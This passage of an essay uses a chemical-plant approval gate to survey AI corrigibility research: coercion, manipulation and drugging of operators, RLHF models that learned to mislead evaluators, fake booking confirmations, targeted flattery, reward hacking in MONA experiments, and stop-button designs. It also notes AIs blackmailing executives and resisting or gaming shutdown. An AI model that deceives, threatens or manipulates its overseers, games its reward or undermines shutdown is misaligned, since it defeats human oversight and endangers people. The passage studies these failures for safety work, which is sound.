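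The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need to stay in rehabilitation. Managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and employees who missed this target risked losing their jobs. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide and did not make coverage decisions. We can't tell from the target how many stays staff would otherwise have extended, but it gave them a personal reason to agree with the algorithm that had nothing to do with the patient.

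This kind of pressure can develop without anyone intending to weaken the gate. A manager may just want to know why one shift refuses twice as many transfers as another. But if the engineers have to write a page explaining each refusal and nothing for an approval, they will soon learn that approving is easier.

### An AI that wants to be switched off

In the cases so far, the AI has wanted permission to act. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, instead propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would put barriers in the way of shutdown and remove them once the AI had done useful work. If the AI developed a dangerous ability, such as hacking, it would use that ability to reach its own off switch and shut down instead of harming anyone.

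Soares and colleagues had objected in 2015 that an AI with a reason to want shutdown would manipulate people into granting it. The plant's AI might threaten to open valve 12 unless the engineer presses the stop button. Goldstein and Robinson accept that such an AI might try to annoy or scare people into shutting it down, and give several replies:

- The failure is a relatively safe one. Once the AI is off, its designers can change the next version so that misbehaviour pays less than doing the work.
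- Designers can respond to misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", which cuts the AI's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone but is not quite off. The AI may then expect to reach its goal sooner by cooperating.
- Developers could use shutdown-seeking AIs only to test their methods, then deploy AIs with other goals. This avoids constant shutdowns in service, but the deployed AIs would no longer switch themselves off if they became dangerous.

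The stop button makes the first reply more plausible. An engineer who gives in to this threat halts the AI, which is usually much safer than approving a transfer under threat. But the AI may need to cause some harm first to show that it is serious, and a gas release at the plant is too dangerous to treat as a lesson for the next version. The slow shutdown also works only if people can impose it before the AI carries out its threat, and if the AI cares how soon it is shut down, since an AI content to wait would lose little by trying a threat first.

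Goldstein and Robinson argue that the objection is decisive only if nobody can design an environment in which making threats brings no advantage. They accept that this may be the case for superintelligent AI. Their standard is reasonable for deciding whether to continue the research, but a plant would need assurance that somebody has designed such an environment and tested it.

### Making threats less useful

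According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, coercion differs from a natural disaster because a coercer who knows that the victim won't yield has less reason to try. A plant can therefore reduce the number of threats by making them less likely to work.

One method is a duress signal. Some burglar alarms accept a second code that appears to switch the alarm off but secretly calls for help. The engineer could have a second way to approve that looks the same to an onlooker but keeps valve 12 shut and alerts security. Suppose opening the valve is worth 100 to the AI and an honest request succeeds 60% of the time, so asking honestly is worth 60. Threatened engineers always appear to comply, but a fraction d of them use the duress signal, after which the plant switches the AI off at a cost to the AI of 400. A threat is then worth

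100 × (1 − d) − 400 × d = 100 − 500d

This is more than 60 only if d is below 0.08. If even one engineer in ten would use the signal, an AI maximising this score would score higher by asking honestly.

The calculation assumes that the AI can be switched off and that the engineer dares to use the signal. Even if the engineer uses it, a blackmailer may publish the secret, or an outsider may hurt the engineer's family. The signal is also hard to hide from the AI, which reads the plant's flow meters and will notice that no acid is moving. A routine delay before every transfer would give security time to respond before the AI could tell which kind of approval it had received. Security may also stop taking alarms seriously if most of them are false. If real coercion happens once in ten years and someone uses the duress signal by mistake once a year, ten alarms in eleven will be false.

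A duress signal is little use when the pressure comes from a manager, since the engineer would be reporting the manager to the company that set the target. Protecting refusals is more useful. The plant could let engineers refuse without giving a reason, keep refusal counts out of pay and promotion, and have safety staff, not production managers, review a random sample of approvals and refusals. Because approvals are reviewed too, engineers can't count on avoiding questions by pressing "approve." The plant will lose some production to unnecessary refusals.

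The plant could also hide who is deciding. A secret ballot protects voters from threats because nobody can check how they voted. If each request went to one of twenty engineers at random and the AI saw only the answer, it could not identify whom to threaten. The blackmailing models needed a particular executive's secrets, and the Mythos 5 agent began by researching the maintainers. Even on a shift too small for anonymity, keeping staff emails and personal records from the AI would remove much of the material it could use for threats.

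Anonymity can conflict with authentication, which is meant to prove that an authorised engineer pressed the button. The plant can have both if the signed record goes to an auditor and the AI learns only that the approval is genuine. But anonymity doesn't protect against threats that work on any operator. For example, an AI that can credibly threaten to blow up the plant can address the threat to whoever is on duty.

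## When the operator is manipulated

A manipulated engineer approves the transfer because they have come to think it is a good idea, while a coerced engineer approves it still thinking it is a bad one. Suppose the AI has noticed that an engineer hates to keep delivery drivers waiting, so it begins its request by mentioning that the truck is already on the road. The engineer hurries past the line about the holding tank and approves. A duress signal would not help, because the engineer doesn't know that anything is wrong and would sincerely describe the decision as their own.

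### When maximising a goal means optimising the user

Yudkowsky, in *User manipulation*, argues that an AI has a reason to influence people by default if achieving its goal involves dealing with them. The reasoning has three premises:

1. The AI chooses whatever behaviour maximises some quantity.
2. That quantity depends partly on what the user says or does.
3. The AI's behaviour can change what the user says or does.

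The AI therefore has a reason to steer the user towards whichever response makes the quantity largest. Developers who ask an AI to maximise such a quantity have in effect told it to optimise the user's response, even if they never thought about manipulation.

Suppose the plant's AI maximises the probability that it carries out the engineer's instructions. The engineer is about to ask for an empty storage tank by six, and the AI has a 70% chance of managing that. If the engineer asked only for enough room for the delivery, the chance would be 99%. A gloomy message about the pumps, with a 50% chance of persuading the engineer to make the smaller request, would raise the AI's overall chance of success from 70% to 84.5%, even if nothing is wrong with the pumps.

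Yudkowsky argues that the problem arises because the instructions are a variable inside the formula instead of a constant outside it. If the AI had to carry out whatever the engineer wrote at the start of the shift, it would gain nothing by changing the engineer's mind later. Approval is harder to make constant because the engineer gives it after the AI has decided what to propose and how to describe it.

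The argument applies to AIs that plan how to get approval and AIs that learn from past approvals, but also to selection without any training. If the plant tries out two AIs and keeps the one whose requests the engineers approve more often, it may be keeping the better manipulator. The argument may not apply to an AI that only imitates requests written by people. Such an AI might copy some of their manipulation, but nothing would push it to manipulate more than they do.

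### What counts as manipulation

Definitions of manipulation differ. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats it as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. The philosopher Robert Noggle describes manipulation as a kind of trickery that puts someone into a faulty mental state, such as a groundless fear. On his account, deception is a special case in which the trickery deliberately causes a false belief.

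Other definitions depend on the manipulator's aims. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective the user can't see. Christiano has proposed a broader test, under which an AI is manipulating a human whenever it optimises its behaviour to have some effect on them. He regards this as the central case that corrigibility is meant to exclude.

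These accounts give different verdicts on some of the messages that an engineer might receive:

| The AI's message | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Hidden aim | Influence aimed at a chosen outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists nine clean transfers and omits a tenth that leaked | Unclear, since the engineer may reason well from what is there | Yes, if the engineer concludes that no transfer has leaked | Yes, if the AI conceals why it chose those nine | Yes, if the AI chose them to get approval |
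| Praises the engineer's quick judgement | Yes, if the praise replaces checking | Yes, if it makes the engineer overconfident | Yes, unless the purpose is obvious | Yes, if the AI wants a quick approval |
| Gives a brilliant argument, when the AI could have argued the opposite just as well | No | Only if the argument misleads | Depends on whether the AI admits what it is doing | Yes, if the AI chose the conclusion first |

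Selective facts are a practical worry because current AIs persuade largely through information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to persuade made it up to 27% more persuasive. These methods worked by getting the models to use more information, and where they increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate. A request full of facts may therefore deserve more checking than a short one.

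An AI that could persuade the engineer of anything would make the approval gate useless, even if it never lied. Suppose 5% of requests are bad, and the engineer approves 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then about one in 180 approved requests is bad. If the AI argues so well that the engineer approves 95% of both kinds, one in 20 approved requests is bad, the same proportion as among all requests before review.

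The plant could test for manipulation without settling on a definition of it. In a simulator, the AI would ask engineers to approve plans that the testers already know to be good or bad. If its explanations raise approval of the bad plans as much as of the good ones, they are not helping the engineers tell good plans from bad ones. The test is less informative if the AI can tell a simulator from the real plant.

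### Counsel and manipulation

Armstrong suggests that manipulation may be easier to define than deception. Manipulation is about getting preferred outcomes, so designers can rule out at least some kinds by forbidding the AI to optimise for certain outcomes, possibly without defining the operator. Deception depends on what the other person ends up believing, so defining it requires a good model of that person.

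Lying can even make somebody's beliefs more accurate. Suppose the true risk is 4% and an engineer always halves the AI's risk estimates. If the AI reports 4%, the engineer believes 2%, but if it lies and reports 8%, the engineer believes the correct figure of 4%.

Designers could try to define honesty by the engineer's behaviour instead. One AI might tell the engineer a fact, and a second might try to reconstruct it from what the engineer does next. But Armstrong points out that this rewards the first AI for making the engineer behave in a certain way, not for informing them. The first AI might teach the engineer to tap out a code, or replace the engineer with something more predictable.

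Christiano's test also raises a problem that Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, described in an online exchange. Dai argued that no objective standard separates manipulation from education or helpful information, so an AI's overseers have to apply their own views, which may be wrong. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI for help with staying alive. The AI converts the user to a religion because belonging to a church provides a support group, and the overseer mistakes this for ordinary religious education. The AI may sincerely be trying to help. Christiano had already said that the AI's own opinion of what it is doing doesn't matter, only what it is optimising for. That answers the point about sincerity, but someone still has to decide which effects on a person the AI may aim for.

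Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that there is a useful dividing line between manipulation and good advice. Byrnes thinks people intuitively trace an action back to somebody's free will, so if Bob lies about what a button does and someone presses it, we say the press was really Bob's doing. But every decision has earlier causes, including good advice, and an AI that understood those causes very well would find no obvious place to draw the line. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

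Byrnes reviews several ways to avoid the problem. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, suggested a stopgap that penalises an AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes objects that even plain facts can change what people want. Another proposal would have the AI supply information without caring what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes finds this appealing but thinks it would make the AI a poor teacher, since explaining something difficult requires caring whether the listener understands.

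In a comment on the post, the researcher John Wentworth argued that a natural definition of manipulation probably exists. He reasoned that a general intelligence has to split problems into smaller ones, and that the parts working on them would ruin one another's work if they could freely overwrite one another's goals. He concluded that any working mind must contain some rule against manipulation between its parts. Byrnes replied that human minds don't work this way, because the larger goal stays active in the background while a person works on a detail. Wentworth admitted that his argument doesn't establish what the rule is, so designers can't use it yet.

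Byrnes wants a definition that would still hold for a superintelligent AI with years to reshape what people want, but an approval gate can work with a weaker one. The engineer wants no leak, no reaction and an on-time delivery, and those goals are fairly settled for the night. Byrnes warns that beliefs and desires are hard to separate, but that matters less when the desires aren't in question. An AI could aim for the engineer to predict correctly what will happen if valve 12 opens. It could also have no stake in which button the engineer presses, though that is harder to achieve.

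### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Two experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary training on approval can produce misleading behaviour that nobody asked for. Both used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

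For the questions, the researchers trained the model to score well with software that imitated human ratings. One version of the software was based on ratings of similar arguments, and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because their human evaluators mostly relied on simple tests. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten student programmers had ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

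| Task and training signal | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the models' answers were correct. The evaluators had not become lazier, since they used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead of human approval, the models improved and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed approval signal caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

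The trained models had learned to invent convincing statistics and to write programs that were hard to follow. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. An AI trained on engineers' approvals could similarly learn which gauges they usually check and propose transfers that look safe on those gauges.

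*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another AI to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the model began to talk users out of travelling. Mixing in standard safety training did little to reduce harmful advice in a therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

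Williams and colleagues also varied the share of simulated therapy patients who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when it was only 2%, the model learned to recognise those patients and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. If one engineer in fifty responds to flattery, an AI might learn to flatter only that engineer, and the plant's average figures would look normal. Hiding the engineer's identity from the AI would make this harder, just as it makes threats harder.

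The researchers designed their simulated users to be exploitable, so the results show what training can find if such people exist, but not how common they are. Wen and colleagues used real evaluators, but with small models and tight time limits, and didn't test whether greater expertise would have protected them.

### How well AI persuades people

More recent experiments have tested much stronger models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. In text conversations about British policy, they moved people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points on average, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

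The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The plant could apply similar limits to its AI's requests. However, the AI would still argue about as well as those debaters, and shorter requests would leave less room for warnings.

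An approval gate registers an action, and getting someone to act may differ from changing their mind. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models persuade people to sign real petitions. In two studies with 14,779 people in total, a conversation raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the models and methods that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. It might therefore be easier for an AI to hurry an engineer who is leaning towards approval than to persuade one who has objected.

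Akbulut and colleagues examined manipulation in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants read information cards that favoured one option. Others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. In one version, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency.

In financial tasks, people who talked to the AI were more likely than those who read the cards to change their minds and to stake a small bonus on their choice. In health tasks, the AI had no significant effect on what people did. The model without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when the researchers asked for them and 8.8% when they didn't,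 but the two versions were about equally persuasive. Counting manipulative phrases in the plant AI's requests would therefore be a poor measure of how much those requests influence the engineer.

Good behaviour in one setting is also weak evidence of good behaviour in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six leading models by how often they manipulated in each of six environments, ranging from negotiation to office-style agent work. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. A supplier's finding that its AI negotiates honestly would therefore be very little evidence that it describes a tank honestly.

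The clearest evidence of little effect comes from everyday use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

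One reason is that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned. But rarity can't explain everything, because the users who were likely to have the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, and their views shifted no more. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the persuasive version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

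### From voters to trained operators

An engineer at a control panel should be harder to manipulate than a voter. The engineer can send someone to check whether the holding tank contains a cleaning agent, whereas many political questions have no agreed answer. The engineer also has training, colleagues and a personal interest in not being poisoned by gas, and can refuse to approve an action even without being able to rebut the argument for it.

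Other differences favour the AI. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to wait for a suitable conversation, whereas the plant's AI can try to persuade the engineer with every request, and the engineer's job is to respond. The engineer may have only two minutes to decide and may have worked with the same AI for years. In the comparison with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 7.0 percentage points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This measures the AI's lead over humans, not its total effect, but it suggests that being well informed does little to remove the AI's advantage.

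Wen and colleagues' experiment resembles an approval gate more closely than the political studies do, because its questions had right answers and its evaluators had relevant experience, a reason to be careful and only a few minutes. They still accepted more wrong answers from the model after it was trained. But student programmers judging exercises differ from shift engineers with instruments. The persuasion studies show that current AI can persuade people in conversation, but none of these experiments measured how often trained operators approve dangerous actions because an AI has manipulated them.

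### Training that ignores later approvals

One reply is to change the training so that manipulating the engineer earns the AI less. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an AI can learn to prepare the engineer early in the night for a request it will make later. *MONA* describes a method that removes this credit. The AI's score for each step is

immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later

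Long-term planning then has to come from the overseer's foresight. The AI can still learn to take a step that helps only much later, if the overseer can see in advance why it is useful.

Suppose the AI can begin the shift with a plain report, which the overseer scores at 5, or with one that praises quick approvals, which the overseer scores at 4. A later approval is worth 10 to the AI, and the engineer will give it with 60% probability after the plain report and 90% after the praise. Ordinary training adds the expected value of that approval to the overseer's score, so the report with praise comes out ahead, at 4 + 9 = 13 against 5 + 6 = 11. Under the one-step method, only the overseer's score counts, and the plain report is ahead by 5 to 4.

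The researchers proved that an AI trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. But it still has an incentive to influence the overseer scoring the current step. If the praise made the overseer score that report at 6, training would favour it again.

They tested the method in three simple settings, giving both kinds of training the same feedback:

- **Programming.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. With one-step training, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on independent ones.
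- **Loans.** A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality predict the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With one-step training, nationality did not affect its decisions.
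- **Boxes.** An agent in a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. If it could plan far enough ahead, it blocked the camera with one box and scored for both. The one-step agent pushed in a single box, as intended.

The benefit disappeared when the overseer's estimate depended on results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking how well it did. The model went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because the tone affected the copy's decisions. If engineers scored the AI's midnight report only after seeing how the rest of the night went, they could reintroduce the incentive the method is meant to remove. To avoid this, they would have to score the report on what they could foresee at midnight.

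Like Christiano's approval-directed agent, an AI trained with this restriction won't learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise as good. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant, and the researchers doubt that their method could have found it. The plant's AI might also never learn an unusual sequence of valves that saves hours. In 2025 the researchers thought the method was probably unnecessary for existing systems, where better monitoring should come first. They were preparing for AIs whose strategies people can't understand well enough to check.

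The method also depends on choosing steps small enough for the overseer to judge. If one step is a whole night's schedule, the AI can do all its manipulating within that step. Training can also leave an AI with goals of its own, and the method can't guarantee that such an AI will never plan ahead, because it only removes the incentive to do so. The overseers in these experiments were programs, so the experiments don't show that the method protects a human from manipulation.

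Much of the manipulation in the 2024 experiments took only one step, so one-step training would not have prevented it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged single answers, and the model in Williams and colleagues' therapy setting gave a single reply.

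## When the operator is drugged or otherwise altered

Unlike manipulation, a drug can distort an operator's judgment without misleading them about the facts. Suppose the engineer has taken a strong sedative for back pain. They read the whole request to open valve 12, notice that the holding tank still contains a cleaning agent, and understand that it reacts with acid. Nobody has threatened or misled them, but the sedative keeps them from worrying about a gas release, so they deliberately press "approve". A clearer description of the tank wouldn't help, and neither would a fingerprint check or a typed confirmation, which the engineer would willingly complete.

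Several kinds of change can affect what an engineer approves:

- Temporary incapacity weakens the engineer's judgement until it wears off. Drink, drugs, illness and a twentieth hour without sleep can all cause it.
- A lasting change of values leaves the engineer wanting different things. Addiction can do this, and so can conditioning, as when an engineer gets a small treat each time a valve opens and comes to enjoy approving.
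- In an ordinary change of mind, the engineer reads the records of a hundred safe transfers and worries less than last year.

Asking the engineer again in the morning exposes temporary incapacity, because a rested engineer will no longer stand by the approval, but an addicted engineer will give the same answer every morning. Asking what the engineer would have said a year ago exposes the addiction, but it also treats every ordinary change of mind as incapacity. A better test is whether the change responds to the facts. An engineer who changed their mind after reading the records would have become more worried if the records had shown ten leaks, whereas a craving pushes towards approval whatever the records show. This test still leaves some cases unclear, because grief or a new baby can change how much risk an engineer will accept without any new evidence about valves, and few people would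 call that incapacity.

### Drunk signatures and incapable patients

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, people lack capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. The cause can be temporary, so drunkenness may count. The test applies to one decision at a time, so an exhausted engineer might be fit to approve a transfer of water but not a transfer of acid.

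The sedated engineer would pass a test of understanding, so the requirement to weigh the information matters. In 2012 an English judge ruled that a woman with severe anorexia lacked the capacity to refuse food, because her fear of gaining weight left her unable to weigh the advantages of eating. The Mental Capacity Act also says that an unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity. This rule protects patients from doctors who disagree with them, but it makes it hard to tell whether an engineer who approves a risky action is impaired by the sedative or just willing to take the risk.

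Contract law gives drunk people less protection. American courts generally uphold a contract that someone signed while drunk unless the other party had reason to know that the signer couldn't understand it or act reasonably. The rule is fair to a sober party who dealt in good faith, but there is no reason to copy it in an approval gate, because a drunk engineer's approval releases the acid whether or not the AI knew the engineer was drunk.

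When a patient can't make a decision, doctors wait if the patient will probably recover in time to make it. If they can't wait, American law often has a relative choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. The main proposals for protecting an approval gate when its operator is drugged work similarly.

### Sedatives, heroin and what a design permits

The thought experiments about drugged operators are arguments about what a design permits, not reports of anything an AI has done. A plant's AI might, for example, also run the ventilation. Its rule lets it open valve 12 only after the engineer has read an honest, complete description and pressed "approve", but doesn't restrict what it does to the air. If a trace of sedative gas would make approval more likely, the AI gains by releasing it, just as it gains by slanting a request. Banning drugs wouldn't be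 enough, because an AI that drew up the shift rota could get part of the same effect by giving one engineer nine night shifts in a row.

In that example the AI gains from the press. Armstrong's *Heroin model* describes an AI that is trying to give a human what they want, and that treats the human's preferences as a fixed fact it can't influence. It still ends up drugging them:

1. The AI can force heroin on the human or leave them alone.
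2. A human who has been forced to take heroin will desperately seek more. One left alone will mildly avoid it.
3. The AI considers many possible preferences, including conditional ones. For example, the human might strongly want heroin if the AI forces it on them, but mildly prefer to avoid it otherwise.
4. The AI assumes that the human acts rationally on whatever preferences they have.
5. At first it believes that heroin is probably bad for the human, so it leaves them alone.
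6. It then learns exactly how humans react. Only the conditional preference fits all of their behaviour.
7. Satisfying a strong preference scores more than satisfying a mild one, so the AI forces heroin on the human.

Learning more about people made this AI behave worse. Further observation can't correct its error, because any behaviour looks rational under some sufficiently complicated preference. The plant's AI could make the same error if it got the engineer hooked on a small pleasure that follows each approval, then treated the eager presses as evidence of what the engineer values most.

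Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the human's behaviour doesn't show which branch is better. The human never chooses whether the AI administers heroin, so subtracting 1,000 from the value of every outcome in which it does would not change the human's predicted behaviour, but could reverse the AI's decision. Taylor also asked why desperately seeking heroin should show that having it is wonderful, when it might equally show that being without it is terrible. Armstrong called this a good point.

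The objection weakens the prediction that the AI will force the drug on people, but it offers little reassurance to anyone running a plant. If behaviour can't settle the question, whether the AI drugs the engineer depends on its starting assumptions, and its designers may not know what those assumptions imply. Taylor suggested comparing the branches by watching whether the human tries to bring about the triggering event or prevent it. An engineer's refusal of the first dose would then count as evidence, so the AI would in effect be consulting the engineer before the drug changed them.

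### Letting the undrugged engineer judge the plan

Byrnes, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), uses a comparison by Abram Demski. An AI that maximises the output of its own scoring function has an incentive to edit the function. If it instead scores each plan with its current function, a plan to edit that function gets a low score. The same approach can protect a human judge. An AI that maximises the engineer's eventual approval may drug the engineer to get it. If the engineer as they are now judges the plan "sedate the engineer at midnight, then ask about valve 12", they will reject it.

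Byrnes explains that a real person can't judge an AI's plans because the AI may consider billions of them, in terms that no human can read. The AI therefore needs a learned imitation of the human, which may differ from the original and knows only what the human knows.

Byrnes finds some encouragement in human pride. Someone who admires an honest person could often win that person's approval by a trick, but is put off by imagining what the person would think of it. This shows that a mind can contain such a judge, though people cheat those they admire fairly often, and Byrnes doesn't know whether the idea leads to a safe AI. At the plant, "the engineer as they are now" is also a poor standard if somebody drugged the engineer yesterday.

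### Treating the engineer's wish as fixed

Another way to stop an AI profiting from a changed mind is to score its plans as if nothing it did could change that mind. *Stop button*, an essay on causal designs, applies this to a button that shuts the AI down. The AI needs a model of the world in which "a human wants to press the button" is a separate variable. It evaluates each plan as follows:

1. It simulates the plan with that variable held at "yes", whatever the plan would really do to people's wishes. Bₛ measures whether the button gets pressed and the AI shuts down.
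2. It simulates the plan again with the variable held at "no". V_f measures how well the AI achieves its ordinary goal.
3. It adds the two and chooses the plan with the highest total, U = Bₛ + V_f.

Suppose that a successful shutdown and a full night's production are each worth 1, and that drugging the engineer costs 1% of production.

| Plan | Bₛ | V_f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the engineer and the button alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
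| Drug the engineer into contentment | 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Drug the engineer unconscious | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disconnect the button | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Press the button itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The AI gains nothing by drugging the engineer into contentment, because the engineer in the first simulation reaches for the button however contented the drug would have made them. Knocking the engineer out is much worse, because they can't reach the button.

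An approval gate could use the same construction. The AI would score a point for a good transfer when the engineer wants one and a point for a shut valve when the engineer doesn't. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* generalises this by proposing to reward an AI for a causal connection between what people want and what happens, instead of for the outcome.

The design removes a motive for changing the engineer's wish, but doesn't check whether the wish is sound. In one of the essay's scenarios, aliens alter people's brains to make them want to press the stop button. The AI presses it for them and scores highly on both counts. Likewise, if a saboteur drugs the engineer into wanting valve 12 open, or the engineer arrives drunk, the AI acts on the resulting wish.

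Accidental presses also remain a problem. In the second simulation, pressing the stop button by accident spoils production, which gives the AI a weak reason to guard against accidents by building a helper that isn't connected to the button. At an approval gate, bumping "approve" with an elbow would open a valve that the engineer wants shut, so the AI would gain by checking before it acted. But it would also gain by acting without a press once it was sure what the engineer wanted. According to the essay, the AI would watch people closely for signs that they want to press the button, and press it for them. Plant managers who want the valve to open only after an actual press would still need a lock on it.

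### An AI that acts on a fiction

Most objections to causal designs start from the fact that the AI's actions affect the engineer's wishes. A commenter on *Stop button* argued that the AI might threaten people as an experiment. If people whose wish is held at "no" stay calm while the others run for the button, the AI can quickly tell which goal to pursue. The author replied that an AI trained only on fixed wishes would never learn that threats affect them, and corrected an error in the essay's account of the training. The commenter answered that a capable AI would work out that people normally respond to threats. Once in the real world, it would notice that nobody was holding their wishes fixed, so its good behaviour in training would guarantee little.

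After a long exchange, the commenter restated the design as an AI that believes people's desire to shut it down is a random process that never depends on its own actions. The commenter found no quick way to break this version and called it progress, but disliked that it relies on a false belief. Anyone could win money from such an AI by betting that people will want to switch it off as soon as it does something alarming.

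Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* examines a related design that fixes the button's position instead of the operator's wish. An imaginary die almost always lands on a blank side. Very rarely, it lands on a side that makes an invisible mechanism hold the button up, or on another that makes the mechanism push it down. The AI's utility depends only on those rare cases, in which pressing the button has no effect, so the AI has no reason to press it or to stop anyone else from pressing it.

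The first problem is again that the AI accepts bad bets. Suppose it gives equal weight to the two rare cases, and the engineer's hand is already moving towards the button. The AI is offered a bet in which it wins 60 if the button stays up and loses 40 if the button goes down. It expects to gain 10, so it accepts, although it will almost certainly lose 40.

The other problem again gives the AI a reason to drug the engineer. In the cases where the mechanism holds the button up, some people will try to press it, find that it doesn't work and attack the AI by other means. Taylor's example is bombs, but the plant's engineer could cut the power. The AI cares about its production in exactly these cases, so it prefers a plan that stops the engineer from reaching the breaker. Taylor suggests it might manipulate people psychologically, and a sedative would also work. Fixing the wish should reduce this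 problem, because an engineer who doesn't want to stop the AI has no reason to cut the power. That works only if the imagined change covers the wish to stop the AI by any means, not just the wish to press one button.

### What the engineer would say after thinking about it

An approval-directed agent acts on the rating it predicts, without anyone pressing a button, so drugging the real engineer may gain it nothing. Christiano's *Approval directed agents* gives one version of the question the agent asks, in which the overseer understands the situation and has a few hours to rate the action from 0 to 1. Using this standard still requires choosing the overseer's starting state and the time allowed, and somebody has to work out the answer.

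If the AI imagines the sedated engineer thinking for a few more hours, the engineer may only come up with better arguments for not caring. Christiano suggests imagining the person spending a few hours at a desk "under completely normal conditions". That excludes the sedative, but someone has to decide what is normal for an engineer who has worked nights for ten years.

Christiano worries that a very long period of reflection could itself change the overseer, who might come to care less about the real world or decide that they were living in a simulation. A few hours is a compromise between answering hastily and reflecting for so long that the overseer's values or beliefs change.

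The AI predicts the answer itself, so nobody sees a mistake until the AI has acted on it. Christiano recommends that in high-stakes settings the overseer should sometimes make the AI consult the real person, even when its prediction is correct. The imagined overseer also has to rate actions carefully. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that the holding tank is dirty, and expects the imagined engineer to know for certain whether it is. If the engineer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, opening the valve has an expected rating of 0.99, and the AI opens it. If the engineer instead marks needless caution down only slightly, rating a shut valve 0.995 when the tank is clean and 1 when it is dirty, leaving the valve shut has an expected rating of about 0.995, slightly higher than opening it.

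### Objections to the ideal adviser

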